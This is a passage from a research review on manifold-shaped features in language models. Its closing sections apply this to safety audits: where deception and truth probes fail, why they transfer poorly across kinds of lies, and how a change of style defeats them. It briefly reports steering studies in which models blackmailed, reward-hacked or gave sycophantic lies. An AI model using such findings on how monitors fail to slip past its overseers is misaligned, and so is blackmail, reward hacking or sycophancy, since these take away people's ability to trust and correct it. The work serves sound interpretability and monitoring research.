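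A position along a curve, however, is a non-linear coordinate, so manifold steering is more exposed to the objection. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that fitting the curve to naturally occurring activations helps rule out arbitrary solutions. How much it rules out depends on the number of values. A smooth curve can pass through seven points in any order, so the activations constrain a weekday curve very little unless we also require it to be short or simple. They constrain a curve much more when it has to pass through 150 character counts or the continuous positions of a car.

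Prediction would be a better test than fit. If a later layer rotates the weekday circle to add three days, we could work out the rotation from two of the days and predict what the layer does to the other five. We could not do this if the layer handled the days as seven separate features. Repeating the experiment with points between the days would show whether the layer uses the whole circle or only seven places on it. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to passing such a test, because one rotation explains how a head compares the character count with many different line widths.

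## Are manifold features confined to numbers, dates and other ordered variables?

The best evidence that models compute with curved shapes comes from calendar terms, numbers and character counts, all of which have an obvious order. If manifold features are limited to such variables, researchers can treat them as a few special cases and describe the rest of a model with single directions. But if most of what a model represents has a curved shape, counting directions will give the wrong number of features.

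The evidence that manifold features are confined to a small niche is that searches have found few of them. Engels and colleagues recognised only three circles in GPT-2 and could not say why there were so few. In the earlier work they review, researchers had found circles in small networks trained on arithmetic and a helix in GPT-2's position vectors, but single directions for the truth of a statement, the state of a board game and a person's year of birth.

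Defenders of the opposite view can reply that the search favoured flat, familiar shapes, because it scored clusters only in planes and relied on people to recognise the results. A curved surface in five dimensions that represents something without an everyday name would be harder to spot than a ring of weekdays in a plot.

Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models. They chose concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour, and wrote template sentences in which little else changed. For each concept, the activations formed a smooth curve or surface. These results show that curves are easy to find for continuous variables, as Karkada and colleagues' account of word statistics predicts, but they don't show how many of a model's variables are continuous.

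Their second search did not start from chosen concepts. It looked for groups of autoencoder elements whose firing depends on one another. Let sᵢ be +1 when element i is active and −1 when it is not. They fitted the probability of each pattern of active elements with an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of elements. hᵢ accounts for how often element i fires, and Jᵢⱼ accounts for how strongly i and j tend to fire together or separately, given all the other elements. Elements linked by large positive or negative values of J form a group.

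In one autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, this search recovered temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a shape that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. Bias and uncertainty add abstract subjects to the list, but both are still matters of degree with a natural order.

Some of the units that Dooms and colleagues describe in their bilinear autoencoder do not represent ordered variables. One separates uses of "said" by context, another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows, and a third places the word "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and colleagues picked these examples from an interactive viewer and did not test whether the model uses the arrangement. Several of the examples consist of separate clusters, which the criterion of Engels and colleagues would probably split into smaller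 features.

### Brackets, tables, indentation and magnitude

Even ordered variables may not form a clean curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the equivalent of Claude's character-count curve in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. Their variables were bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, table row and column, and the order of magnitude of a number.

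They averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. For the Gemma models they also examined the 20 autoencoder elements that varied most with each variable. They called an element selective if its peak was more than three times its average.

| Variable | Components needed | Selective elements, Gemma 2B and 9B | Best probe score on new text |
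|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15 and 9 | 53–57% |
| Table column | 1 | not listed | 98–100% |
| Table row | 1–4 | 8 and 10 | 75–82% |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 7 and 8 | 94–95% |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | 12 and 10 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bracket depth had the cleanest tiling. One element detected depth zero, another's activation rose steadily with depth, and a third's peaked at the maximum depth. For indentation and table rows, the elements mostly detected the starting value. For magnitude, many elements were selective, but none had activation that rose or fell steadily, and Bassi and Tomar found no coherent shape.

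Bracket depth and table column have been described as one-dimensional manifolds like the character count. The character-count curve takes six dimensions to contain, but for each of the other two, one principal component captures over 90 per cent of the variance in the average activations. Those averages therefore lie close to a straight line, so these two cases are better evidence for the one-direction hypothesis than for manifolds.

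The bracket result is also the least secure. In Gemma 2B, depths 2 to 10 share nearly the same direction, while depth zero has a different one. Much of the line may therefore reflect only whether the token is inside any brackets. The probes were at least 99 per cent accurate on their training data but only 53 to 57 per cent accurate on new text, where guessing would give about 9 per cent.

Bassi and Tomar propose that a variable's representation has a simple shape when the model can read the variable from the current token, and a more complicated one when it has to combine information from several positions. This explanation doesn't fit bracket depth well, because a closing bracket looks the same at depth two as at depth seven. They call the pattern tentative because it is based on only four tasks.

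The missing shape for magnitude need not contradict the number helix, because averaging all the numbers with the same order of magnitude would erase most of even a perfect helix. Every number from 10 to 99, for example, goes into one average. If these numbers are equally common, they go around the circle with period 10 exactly nine times and the circle with period 5 exactly 18 times, so their positions on each circle average to zero.

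To test these subspaces, Bassi and Tomar replaced an activation's three leading components with those from a token that had a different value. A probe's accuracy then fell at least 28 times as much as when they replaced three random directions. They point out that this shows where the information is, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it. Some attention heads in Qwen strongly rearrange the indentation averages while keeping them in order, which hints that the model uses this information. Other heads rearrange the magnitude averages just as strongly but scramble their order.

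### Letting several shapes compete

A researcher who expects a circle and plots the data until one appears has not shown that a circle fits better than a line. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, make shapes compete on the same activations. Their method works as follows:

1. Write prompts that differ in one variable. A typical prompt says when each of three people took a bus and ends with "The first person that took a bus was".
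2. Record the activation xᵢ at a chosen token, and label it with the value yᵢ for the person who is the right answer. Dates run from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December.
3. Choose a candidate shape by stating how far apart any two values should be. If δ is the difference between two labels, the distance is δ on a line and 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) on a circle. For separate clusters, it is 0 for equal values and 1 for all others.
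4. Find the linear map W into three dimensions that best reproduces those distances, by minimising Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)² over all pairs.
5. Apply W to activations that played no part in the fitting, and compute the stress, Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ². A stress of zero is a perfect fit.
6. Repeat this for seven candidate shapes and compare their stress.

The candidates predict different distances between 1 January and 31 December. The distance is 1 on the line, which is the maximum, and 0 on the circle.

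Tiblias and colleagues found that a circle fitted dates best in three models with two to three billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When they kept the same kind of sentences but asked who was born in a particular season, separate clusters fitted best at the end of the prompt. For historical events between 1900 and 2000, a semicircle fitted best in at least one of the models.

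The change from a circle to clusters affects how many features we count. The four clusters are equally distant from one another, like the three dog breeds, which Engels and colleagues would split into several features. The same dates can therefore form one feature when the question is about order and several when it is about seasons, which a catalogue listing one shape per variable would miss.

Using three dimensions limits which shapes can score well. Four clusters can be equally far apart in three dimensions, but seven would need six, so the method could not give a good score to seven fully separate weekdays. Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions. They also warn that different shapes often have nearly the same stress, so they repeated the comparison on many splits of the data and applied significance tests.

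The reported total of more than 60,000 recovered manifolds is not a count of separate features, because the method fits every candidate shape again for each task, layer and model. The study covers five temporal tasks and three variants, plus smaller experiments on geography and on a pair of temporal variables.

Adding noise to the identified subspaces made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in random subspaces had little effect. Models also did better on tasks where the shape fitted more closely. The noise experiment shows that the models' answers depend on the information in these subspaces, but noise would also damage a set of separate date features.

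For geography, they found structures that different models share. Researchers have not settled how to count such features. Engels and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark's earlier work on latitude and longitude as evidence for one-dimensional representations, while Tiblias and colleagues cite it as an example of a multidimensional manifold.

### Colour

Models can also represent perceptual variables, such as colour, on manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as a further dimension. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one colour to the average for another, the names the model gave to colour codes changed smoothly. This result is the best evidence that a model's output depends on position along a colour manifold, though it doesn't show how the model computes with the surface.

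Other studies have described the shape without showing that models use it. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that hue forms a closed loop in models that process both images and text. The loop is uneven because hues that people call "green" bunch together. This fits the idea that a model can represent both a continuum and a few privileged points on it.

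Text alone can supply part of the structure of colour perception. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that a few dimensions of the models' representations of colour terms explained much of the variation in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances approximate the differences people see. Simple co-occurrence statistics also captured some of it.

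*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is more cautious about the match with human vision. It reports a compact arrangement of colours that is partly shared across languages but agrees only weakly with CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. Where there is agreement, it peaks in the middle layers and drops sharply at the output. The arrangement may therefore reflect how people talk about colours more than how colours look.

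### Emotion and truth

Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle, the circumplex, according to valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) plotted vectors for 171 emotions in a Gemma model not trained to act as an assistant. Their principal components, calculated without emotion ratings, gave a similar arrangement. For example, "playful" and "excited" were in one corner, and "depressed" and "sullen" were in the opposite one.

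More of the words fell on the negative side than the positive, which the study traced to the word list. Based on human ratings, 101 of the 161 emotions were expected to be on the negative side, but only 88 were. As with calendar prompts, the plot partly reflects the researcher's choice of inputs.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) recovered the two axes by asking the model to rate each emotion and fitting linear maps from emotion vectors to the ratings. The maps' outputs correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The circular arrangement of emotions was similar across models.

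There is also evidence that models use emotion directions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which steering along these directions changed sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also describes steering along the valence and arousal axes to control refusal and sycophancy.

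Steering along the valence or arousal axis does not test whether the circle is a single feature. If valence and arousal vary independently and each affects behaviour by itself, they are two one-dimensional features plotted against each other. To show that the circle is one feature, a researcher would have to move an activation around it at a constant distance from the centre and find an effect that the separate axes do not predict.

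A plane also leaves out much of what distinguishes emotions. In the Gemma plot, "outraged" and "nervous" are in the same corner, although the first is a form of anger and the second is closer to fear. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, trained text embeddings to place emotions on a circle. These embeddings were easier to interpret and lost less when reduced to a few dimensions, but they were worse than conventional embeddings at distinguishing fine-grained emotions. The circumplex may be a good summary of an arrangement that has more dimensions.

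Truth value is the clearest example of a concept represented by a single direction, and Engels and colleagues list it among those for which earlier work had found one. However, a variable with only two values could hardly have given any other result, since two points always lie on a line. Researchers could test this better by looking at degrees of confidence, or at whether "true" has the same direction in different kinds of statement.

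### Beliefs about a hidden state

Transformers trained on artificial sequences provide the strongest case for a manifold whose values have no order. The sequences come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can never be sure of the state, so the best strategy is to keep a probability for each state and update them all after every token.

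With three hidden states, the probabilities are three non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so they define a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. Suppose the observer starts at the centre and sees a token with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.1 in each of the others. The updated point is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), near corner A, before the observer allows for the next move between states. Repeated updates can spread the possible points over the triangle in a fractal pattern.

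*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looked for this pattern in trained transformers. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every input sequence and fitted a linear map from the activations to those beliefs. The map recovered the triangle with its fractal. This fit is much less likely to occur by accident than a ring of seven weekdays, because the map has to place many sequences correctly.

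A linear map shows that the belief is present, and theory gives a reason to expect the model to need it. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a model that minimises its prediction error has to represent the probabilities of all future sequences, and the belief contains the information needed to do so. The paper also interprets attention as moving information within the triangle to build up the final belief. This connects the shape to the computation more closely than a plot does, but the evidence does not come from intervening on the belief.

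Engels and colleagues accept the fractal as a "clear example of a necessary multi-dimensional feature", but note that it comes from a toy setting. In ordinary text the hidden states are unknown, so researchers cannot calculate the correct beliefs and compare them with a model's activations. If language models track uncertainty about topic, speaker or genre in the same way, such shapes could be very common, and a search for circles would find none of them.

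### Images and robots

In vision models, the orientation of an edge or a curve is an obvious candidate for a manifold feature, since it varies continuously and wraps around. Engels and colleagues mention early work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, which found line features that the network combines into curve detectors. Detectors for different orientations would tile a circle, just as the seven weekday elements do. The circuit shows how the network builds the detectors, but it does not establish that later layers use orientation as one variable.

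*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) searches for manifold features in image models using block-sparse featurizers, which resemble Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that a whole colour circle can switch on as one unit.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same tool to models that control robots. The blocks it found cover perception, language, the robot's sense of its own position, the state of the task and progress through an episode, a much wider range than dates and numbers. The design favours multidimensional units, so the range of subjects is more informative than the number of dimensions.

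### Where models have been shown to use the shape

The table separates evidence that a model uses a representation from evidence that the representation merely exists.

| Variable | Reported shape | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | Circle | Moving the activation changes calendar answers |
| Numbers | Helix | Replacing the activation changes sums |
| Characters in a line | Curve in six dimensions | Removing it spoils line breaks, and attention heads rotate it |
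| Bracket depth, table column | Nearly straight line | None for behaviour |
| Indentation | Curve in two or three dimensions | Some heads rearrange it in order |
| Dates in questions | Circle or clusters, depending on the question | Noise in the subspace harms answers |
| Colour, temperature | Curved surface or curve | Steering along it changes the model's descriptions |
| Emotion | Circle | Steering works along the axes, but the circle is untested |
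| Truth of a statement | Single direction | Not a manifold |
| Beliefs about hidden states | Fractal in a triangle | Theory predicts it in toy models |
| Political bias, scientific uncertainty | Shapes found by unsupervised search | None yet |

Manifolds have been found across too wide a range of subjects to be confined to dates and numbers. However, models have been shown to *compute* with a manifold's shape only when the variable is ordered or cyclic. This limit may reflect what researchers can test. They can design an intervention in advance for a number or a date because they know which point should produce which answer, but there is no known calculation to check for the various uses of "said".

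### What share of the features?

Even a long catalogue of manifold features could describe only a tiny part of a model. One way to measure their prevalence is to divide their number by the total number of features, but the result depends on how one counts each manifold. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 elements, 50 of which tile five circles. Manifolds make up 5 per cent of the features if each element counts as one, but only about 0.5 per cent (five of 955) if each circle does.

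The closest thing to such a figure for GPT-2 comes from Engels and colleagues, who inspected roughly 500 clusters and recognised three circles, or 0.6 per cent. This is not an estimate for the whole model, because the clusters vary greatly in size and the count leaves out every shape that the clustering broke up or nobody could interpret.

Dooms and colleagues come closer to a survey. They counted the dimensions that each unit of their tool needs in one layer of a small Qwen model. They conclude from the composite version of the tool that much of the structure is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. But the quadratic version gave the opposite answer for the same layer, and the units have not been shown to be features that the model uses.

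### What share of the activation?

A second measure is the share of the variance in a model's activations that lies in manifold features. This can differ greatly from the share of features that are manifolds. Suppose one token in 1,000 mentions a weekday, and the weekday circle accounts for 10 per cent of the variance at those tokens. The circle then accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the variance overall. A position curve that accounts for 2 per cent of the variance at every token would contribute 200 times as much, although each counts as one feature.

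Nobody has added up these contributions over ordinary text, but some researchers have looked for indirect evidence in what autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the linear map that best predicts the autoencoder's error from the activation. They called the predicted part "linear error" and the remainder "nonlinear error".

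The map predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear part.

This remainder may come from manifolds, as a small calculation illustrates. Suppose eight elements each cover an equal arc of a circle, and the autoencoder uses only the nearest element for each point. The average squared error is about 5 per cent of the circle's squared radius. The error changes sign within each arc as the point moves, so a linear map cannot capture about 95 per cent of it.

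However, by the same calculation, the error should shrink as elements are added, from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent with 16 elements. A constant nonlinear error is consistent with tiling only if larger autoencoders do not give the manifold more elements, or if the shapes have so many dimensions that extra elements hardly reduce the error.

Manifolds can also produce linear error. If an autoencoder ignores a plane completely, the error contains the activation's projection onto that plane, which is an exact linear function of the activation. Ignoring an ordinary single direction has the same effect. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) points to this more mundane source of error, since autoencoders learn features frequent in their training data and miss rare concepts. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts therefore cannot identify multidimensional features.

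Engels, Smith and Tegmark found signs that the nonlinear error is more than a collection of features not yet learned. In one test, they checked whether a linear probe on the activation can predict a vector's squared length. If the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are either off or at a typical strength, the probe can detect which are on and add up their contributions. The probe's predictions were almost perfect for the whole activation but notably worse for the nonlinear error.

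A flat circle centred on zero would also fail this test. Its vectors have the same squared length for every day of the week, but any linear readout from its plane averages to zero over the week, so the probe cannot detect whether a day is present. A cone would do better, because the coordinate along its axis gives the feature's strength. The poor result for the nonlinear error is compatible with hidden circles, but also with errors that the autoencoder introduces.

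A new autoencoder trained only on the nonlinear part of the error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained only on the linear part. The elements of the nonlinear one were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Choosing better strengths for the existing elements reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. None of these experiments measured how much of the error comes from multidimensional features.

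A more direct test is whether tools with multidimensional units reconstruct activations with less error, and the later evidence is mixed. Dooms and colleagues' composite units did better than their one-dimensional ones. Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks did slightly worse than standard autoencoders on GPT-2, though that comparison did not equalise description length.

Even a complete explanation of the autoencoder's error would not show how much of the variance lies in manifolds. In the tiling example, the error is 5 per cent of the circle, and the autoencoder reconstructs the other 95 per cent with many elements that look like ordinary features. Most of the manifold structure could therefore be in the variance that researchers already regard as explained.

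### What share of the behaviour?

The third measure is how much a model's outputs depend on manifold features. This can't be inferred from how much of the activation the features take up, because a large representation can have no effect on the output and a small one can determine the answer.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced an activation in Gemma 2 9B with its autoencoder reconstruction, which makes the model's predictions worse. They then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and each part restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, but we cannot attribute that effect to manifolds without knowing what the error consists of.

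The interventions on known shapes have the opposite limitation. They isolate a particular representation, but measure its effect on tasks designed to require it. Removing the line-position subspace hardly changed Claude's predictions except where a line break came next, so a representation can have a large effect on a chosen task but little effect on predictions across text in general.

To estimate how much of a model's behaviour manifolds explain, researchers could replace the position on every shape in the catalogue with an average, leave the intensity unchanged, and measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. This would show how much the model depends on those positions, regardless of whether it treats them as one feature or many. None of these studies reports such a measurement, so they give good evidence that manifolds are ubiquitous in the sense of covering many subjects,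 but very little evidence that they explain much of a model's behaviour.

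## Would the answer change what a safety audit can find?

Even a rare multidimensional shape would matter a great deal if it represented an intention to deceive. Auditors checking a language model for dangerous tendencies can use features in three ways. They can search a labelled dictionary for elements with worrying descriptions and read the texts that activate them. They can train a probe for a concept they have already chosen and raise an alarm when its reading passes a threshold. They can also change a direction inside the model and check whether its behaviour changes. All three methods usually treat a concept as one direction, so each could fail if the concept fills a plane or a larger subspace.

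### An alarm for a concept on a circle

Suppose the states of a dangerous concept are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, and texts without the concept have activations near zero. An alarm fires when an activation's projection onto one direction exceeds 0.5. A state at an angle φ from that direction has a projection of cos φ, which exceeds 0.5 only when the state is within 60 degrees of the direction on either side. The alarm therefore catches the states in 120 of the 360 degrees, or one third of them.

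If any one direction can set off the alarm, three directions placed 120 degrees apart catch every point on the circle except the three where the arcs they cover meet. Two directions can't do this at any useful threshold, because the threshold has to be above zero to keep the alarm silent on texts without the concept, and each direction then covers less than half of the circle.

An auditor who knows the plane could instead measure the length of the activation's projection onto it. Suppose each coordinate also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a fair comparison, the thresholds in the table make each of the three alarms fire on 0.6 per cent of the texts without the concept.

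| Alarm | Threshold | States caught |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.50 | 33% |
| Any of three directions | 0.57 | 88% |
| Length within the plane | 0.64 | 97% |

The alarm with three directions needs a higher threshold than the single one because it has three chances to fire by mistake.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes detectors with up to 16 probes that flag a token if any probe fires. During fitting, each harmful or dishonest token is assigned to one probe, which is trained to flag it, while all the probes are trained not to flag harmless tokens. Training a model with these detectors gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and usefulness whether they had one probe or several, so the extra directions brought no clear benefit there.

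A circle centred on zero is close to the worst case for a single probe. On a cone, such as GPT-2's weekday representation, one probe along the axis can detect that some day is present, but not which one.

The choice of training examples matters as much as the shape. If an auditor trains a linear probe on states from the whole centred circle, the states average to zero and the probe performs badly even on its training data, so the auditor can see the problem. If all the examples come from one arc, the probe can miss most of the concept and still perform perfectly on its training data, so the auditor gets no warning.

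Interventions can also miss part of a multidimensional representation. An auditor might remove an activation's projection onto one direction to test whether the model uses the concept. On the circle, this erases a state that lies along that direction but leaves a state at right angles to it untouched. On average, half of the squared length remains, so unchanged behaviour would not show that the model doesn't use the concept.

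The effect of adding a direction also depends on the starting state. Adding (1, 0) to a state at (0, 1) turns it by 45 degrees, but adding the same vector to a state at (−1, 0) cancels the concept. An average over many prompts could hide both effects.

### Two directions for truth

Truth is the safety-relevant concept with the most detailed geometry. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why probes trained on plain factual statements fail on statements containing "not". They recorded activations from Llama 3 8B and several other models for true and false statements on six topics, and approximated each activation as

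topic average + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

The usual measure of such directions is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means that false statements tend to get the higher readings. The general direction scored 0.98 on plain and negated statements together. The other direction scored close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

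A simplified version shows why the earlier probes failed. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, so that they can serve as axes:

| Statement | Coordinates | Reading along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Plain, false | (−1, −1) | −1.41 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1) | 0 |

A probe trained only on plain statements points along the diagonal, which separates them best but cannot distinguish true from false negated ones.

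The four points form a square, like the four seasons in the earlier example. If all four cases are equally common, the two coordinates are independent, so by the criterion of Engels and colleagues this plane contains two one-dimensional features rather than one irreducible feature. The second feature, τp, is 1 exactly when the statement would be true without the word "not". The two features always agree on plain statements, so a probe trained on those statements could have learned either one.

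Bürger and colleagues found that two principal components explained over 60 per cent of the truth-related variance, and that adding German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third. They conclude only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. They measured the truth-related variance after subtracting topic averages and averaging over statements. In the raw activations, the same two components explained only about 10 per cent.

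They also tested whether the result helps detect lies. They had Llama 3 8B play roles, such as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites from a buyer, and picked out 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. A classifier built from the general truth direction and a direction for negation was right 93.8 per cent of the time, although it was trained only on simple factual statements. Ordinary logistic regression was right 79 per cent of the time.

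This improvement came from an alarm with a single direction. The new classifier adds a weighted truth reading to a weighted negation reading, which is equivalent to one dot product with a combined direction. Knowing about the second dimension helped the researchers choose a better direction. A simpler method that takes the difference between the average true and average false activations reached 90.5 per cent.

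### One kind of deception or many?

Deception is harder to define than truth, and the evidence about the number of dimensions in its representation is easy to misread. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, instructed to answer honestly or deceptively. A probe using only the first principal component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe using the first five had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. Kumar concludes that these results decisively reject the single-direction hypothesis.

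However, a linear probe on five components computes a weighted sum of them, so it still measures activations along one direction. The probe on the full activation also measures one direction, and it scored at least 0.998. The experiment shows only that the direction in which activations vary most differs from the direction that separates honest from deceptive answers, which is unsurprising because activations also vary with topic and wording.

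Poor transfer between datasets is a better reason to suspect several features. When Kumar trained a probe for the 27B model on deliberately false answers to factual questions, it scored 0.46 on deception in role-play and 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. In the second case, it usually gave honest answers higher readings than dishonest ones. Reversing the probe's sign would have produced a useful detector, but an auditor would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know this.

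Even so, the probe may have learned the wrong thing from a narrow set of examples. In 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite its instructions. The probe scored these the same as successful lies, so it may be detecting the instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself. The 27B probe also fell to chance when the model changed style, for example by answering like a pirate. Training the probe on four styles, without changing its geometry, restored its AUROC to 0.983 on four others.

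*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of material on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well between five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But a probe trained on all the kinds together performed about as well on each kind as the best individual probe.

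These results are compatible, since two perpendicular features would produce both. Suppose factual lies shift the activation by (1, 0) and sycophantic lies shift it by (0, 1). A probe trained on factual lies gives 0 for sycophantic ones, while a probe along the diagonal gives 0.71 for both. So finding one direction that detects both kinds of lie doesn't show that the model has one general feature for deception.

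A shared probe also gets weaker as the number of kinds grows. If n shifts are perpendicular and each has length 1, the highest reading the probe can give equally for all of them is 1/√n, which is 0.25 for 16 kinds, while the noise stays the same. Separate probes would each keep the full reading of 1, but using more probes creates more chances for a false alarm.

Counting the directions that separate true from false does not settle the number of features either. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all kinds of truth, removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe. After five rounds they had five perpendicular directions that all worked across domains. But suppose one feature shifts the activation by (3, 4) between false and true statements, and the first probe points along (1, 0) because the first coordinate is less noisy. Removing that direction still leaves true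 and false statements 4 apart along the second axis, so another probe can detect the same feature.

Ying and colleagues found stronger evidence of specialised features by removing the general directions and then training probes on one kind of truth at a time. These probes remained accurate on their own kind and fell towards chance on the others. In the smaller Llama 8B, moving activations along most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while moving them along the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specialised ones that is good for monitoring but not for steering.

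An auditor therefore can't substitute one test for the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found cases where detecting deception and controlling it did not go together. A probe may still be a good detector when steering along its direction has no effect, and a direction that steers effectively may be a poor detector.

The geometry can also change when a developer trains a model to be an assistant. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but probes trained the same way scored 0.62 in the chat version. An auditor who has checked a probe on one version of a model should therefore check it again on the next.

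### Personas, emotions and refusal

Character traits also take more than one dimension to describe. Researchers can build a vector for a role by asking a language model to answer questions in character and averaging its activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes this method for 275 characters, such as an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared between 377 and 463 role vectors of this kind. It took 4 to 19 principal components, depending on the model, to explain 70 per cent of the variance among them. The first component measures how far the model is from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

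A monitor that tracked only this component could detect that a model had left its usual role, but might not distinguish a harmless character from a dangerous one. The persona components also explained 19 to 34 per cent of the activation variance in ordinary assistant replies, so character seems to account for much of that variance. The same components may also reflect style and subject matter, however.

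In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), the first component explains 37 per cent of the variance among 385 personality traits and mostly concerns intellectual competence. The second explains 22 per cent and separates warm traits from hostile ones. An auditor who watched only the first component could miss a shift from warmth to hostility.

However, these results don't show that a persona is one irreducible feature. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, and competence and warmth could well be independent features that both happen to describe people. An auditor can monitor both with two probes without deciding whether they form one feature.

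Emotion is the most likely candidate for a circular feature that matters to safety. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments mentioned earlier, in which emotion directions influenced blackmail and other behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* measures how closely 27 emotions follow a circle in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models. The score is the emotions' average distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would score infinity, and points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83. Llama scored 4.08, and the Qwen models scored 3.13 and 2.76. Only Llama's score is clearly higher than the disc's, so the emotions in the Qwen models may fill a plane rather than form a circle.

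The same experiments show how an auditor who relies on one principal component could miss arousal. In Llama, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Such an auditor could confuse sadness with anger, since both are unpleasant and they differ mainly in arousal. But a weighted combination of components does recover arousal, and that combination is itself one direction, so an auditor with arousal ratings could still find it with an ordinary probe.

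Work on refusal also reports more than one dimension.

For all these concepts, the evidence is much stronger for several directions than for an irreducible shape. Either way, a probe trained on examples of one kind can miss the others. But this problem is easier to fix if the features are separate, because an auditor can add a probe for each kind without reconstructing a curve.

### When the auditor knows what to look for

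By Olah's argument about rays, a probe for a known concept should work nearly as well even if the concept lies on a manifold, because any one property fixed in advance still corresponds to a direction. The argument is convincing for a property as specific as Tuesday. But "deception" may be more like "some day of the week", which covers many rays. In that case, a single probe is enough only if those rays share a component, as the rays of a cone do.

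Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, provide a direct comparison. They tested linear probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets, with the following average results:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen from 23 types | 0.797 |

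The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each winner after seeing the test results. But when they trained probes on examples from the datasets themselves, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Olah's claim therefore holds up well for most of these datasets, because one direction is enough once the kind of deception is known and examples are available, although choosing that direction without examples is much harder.

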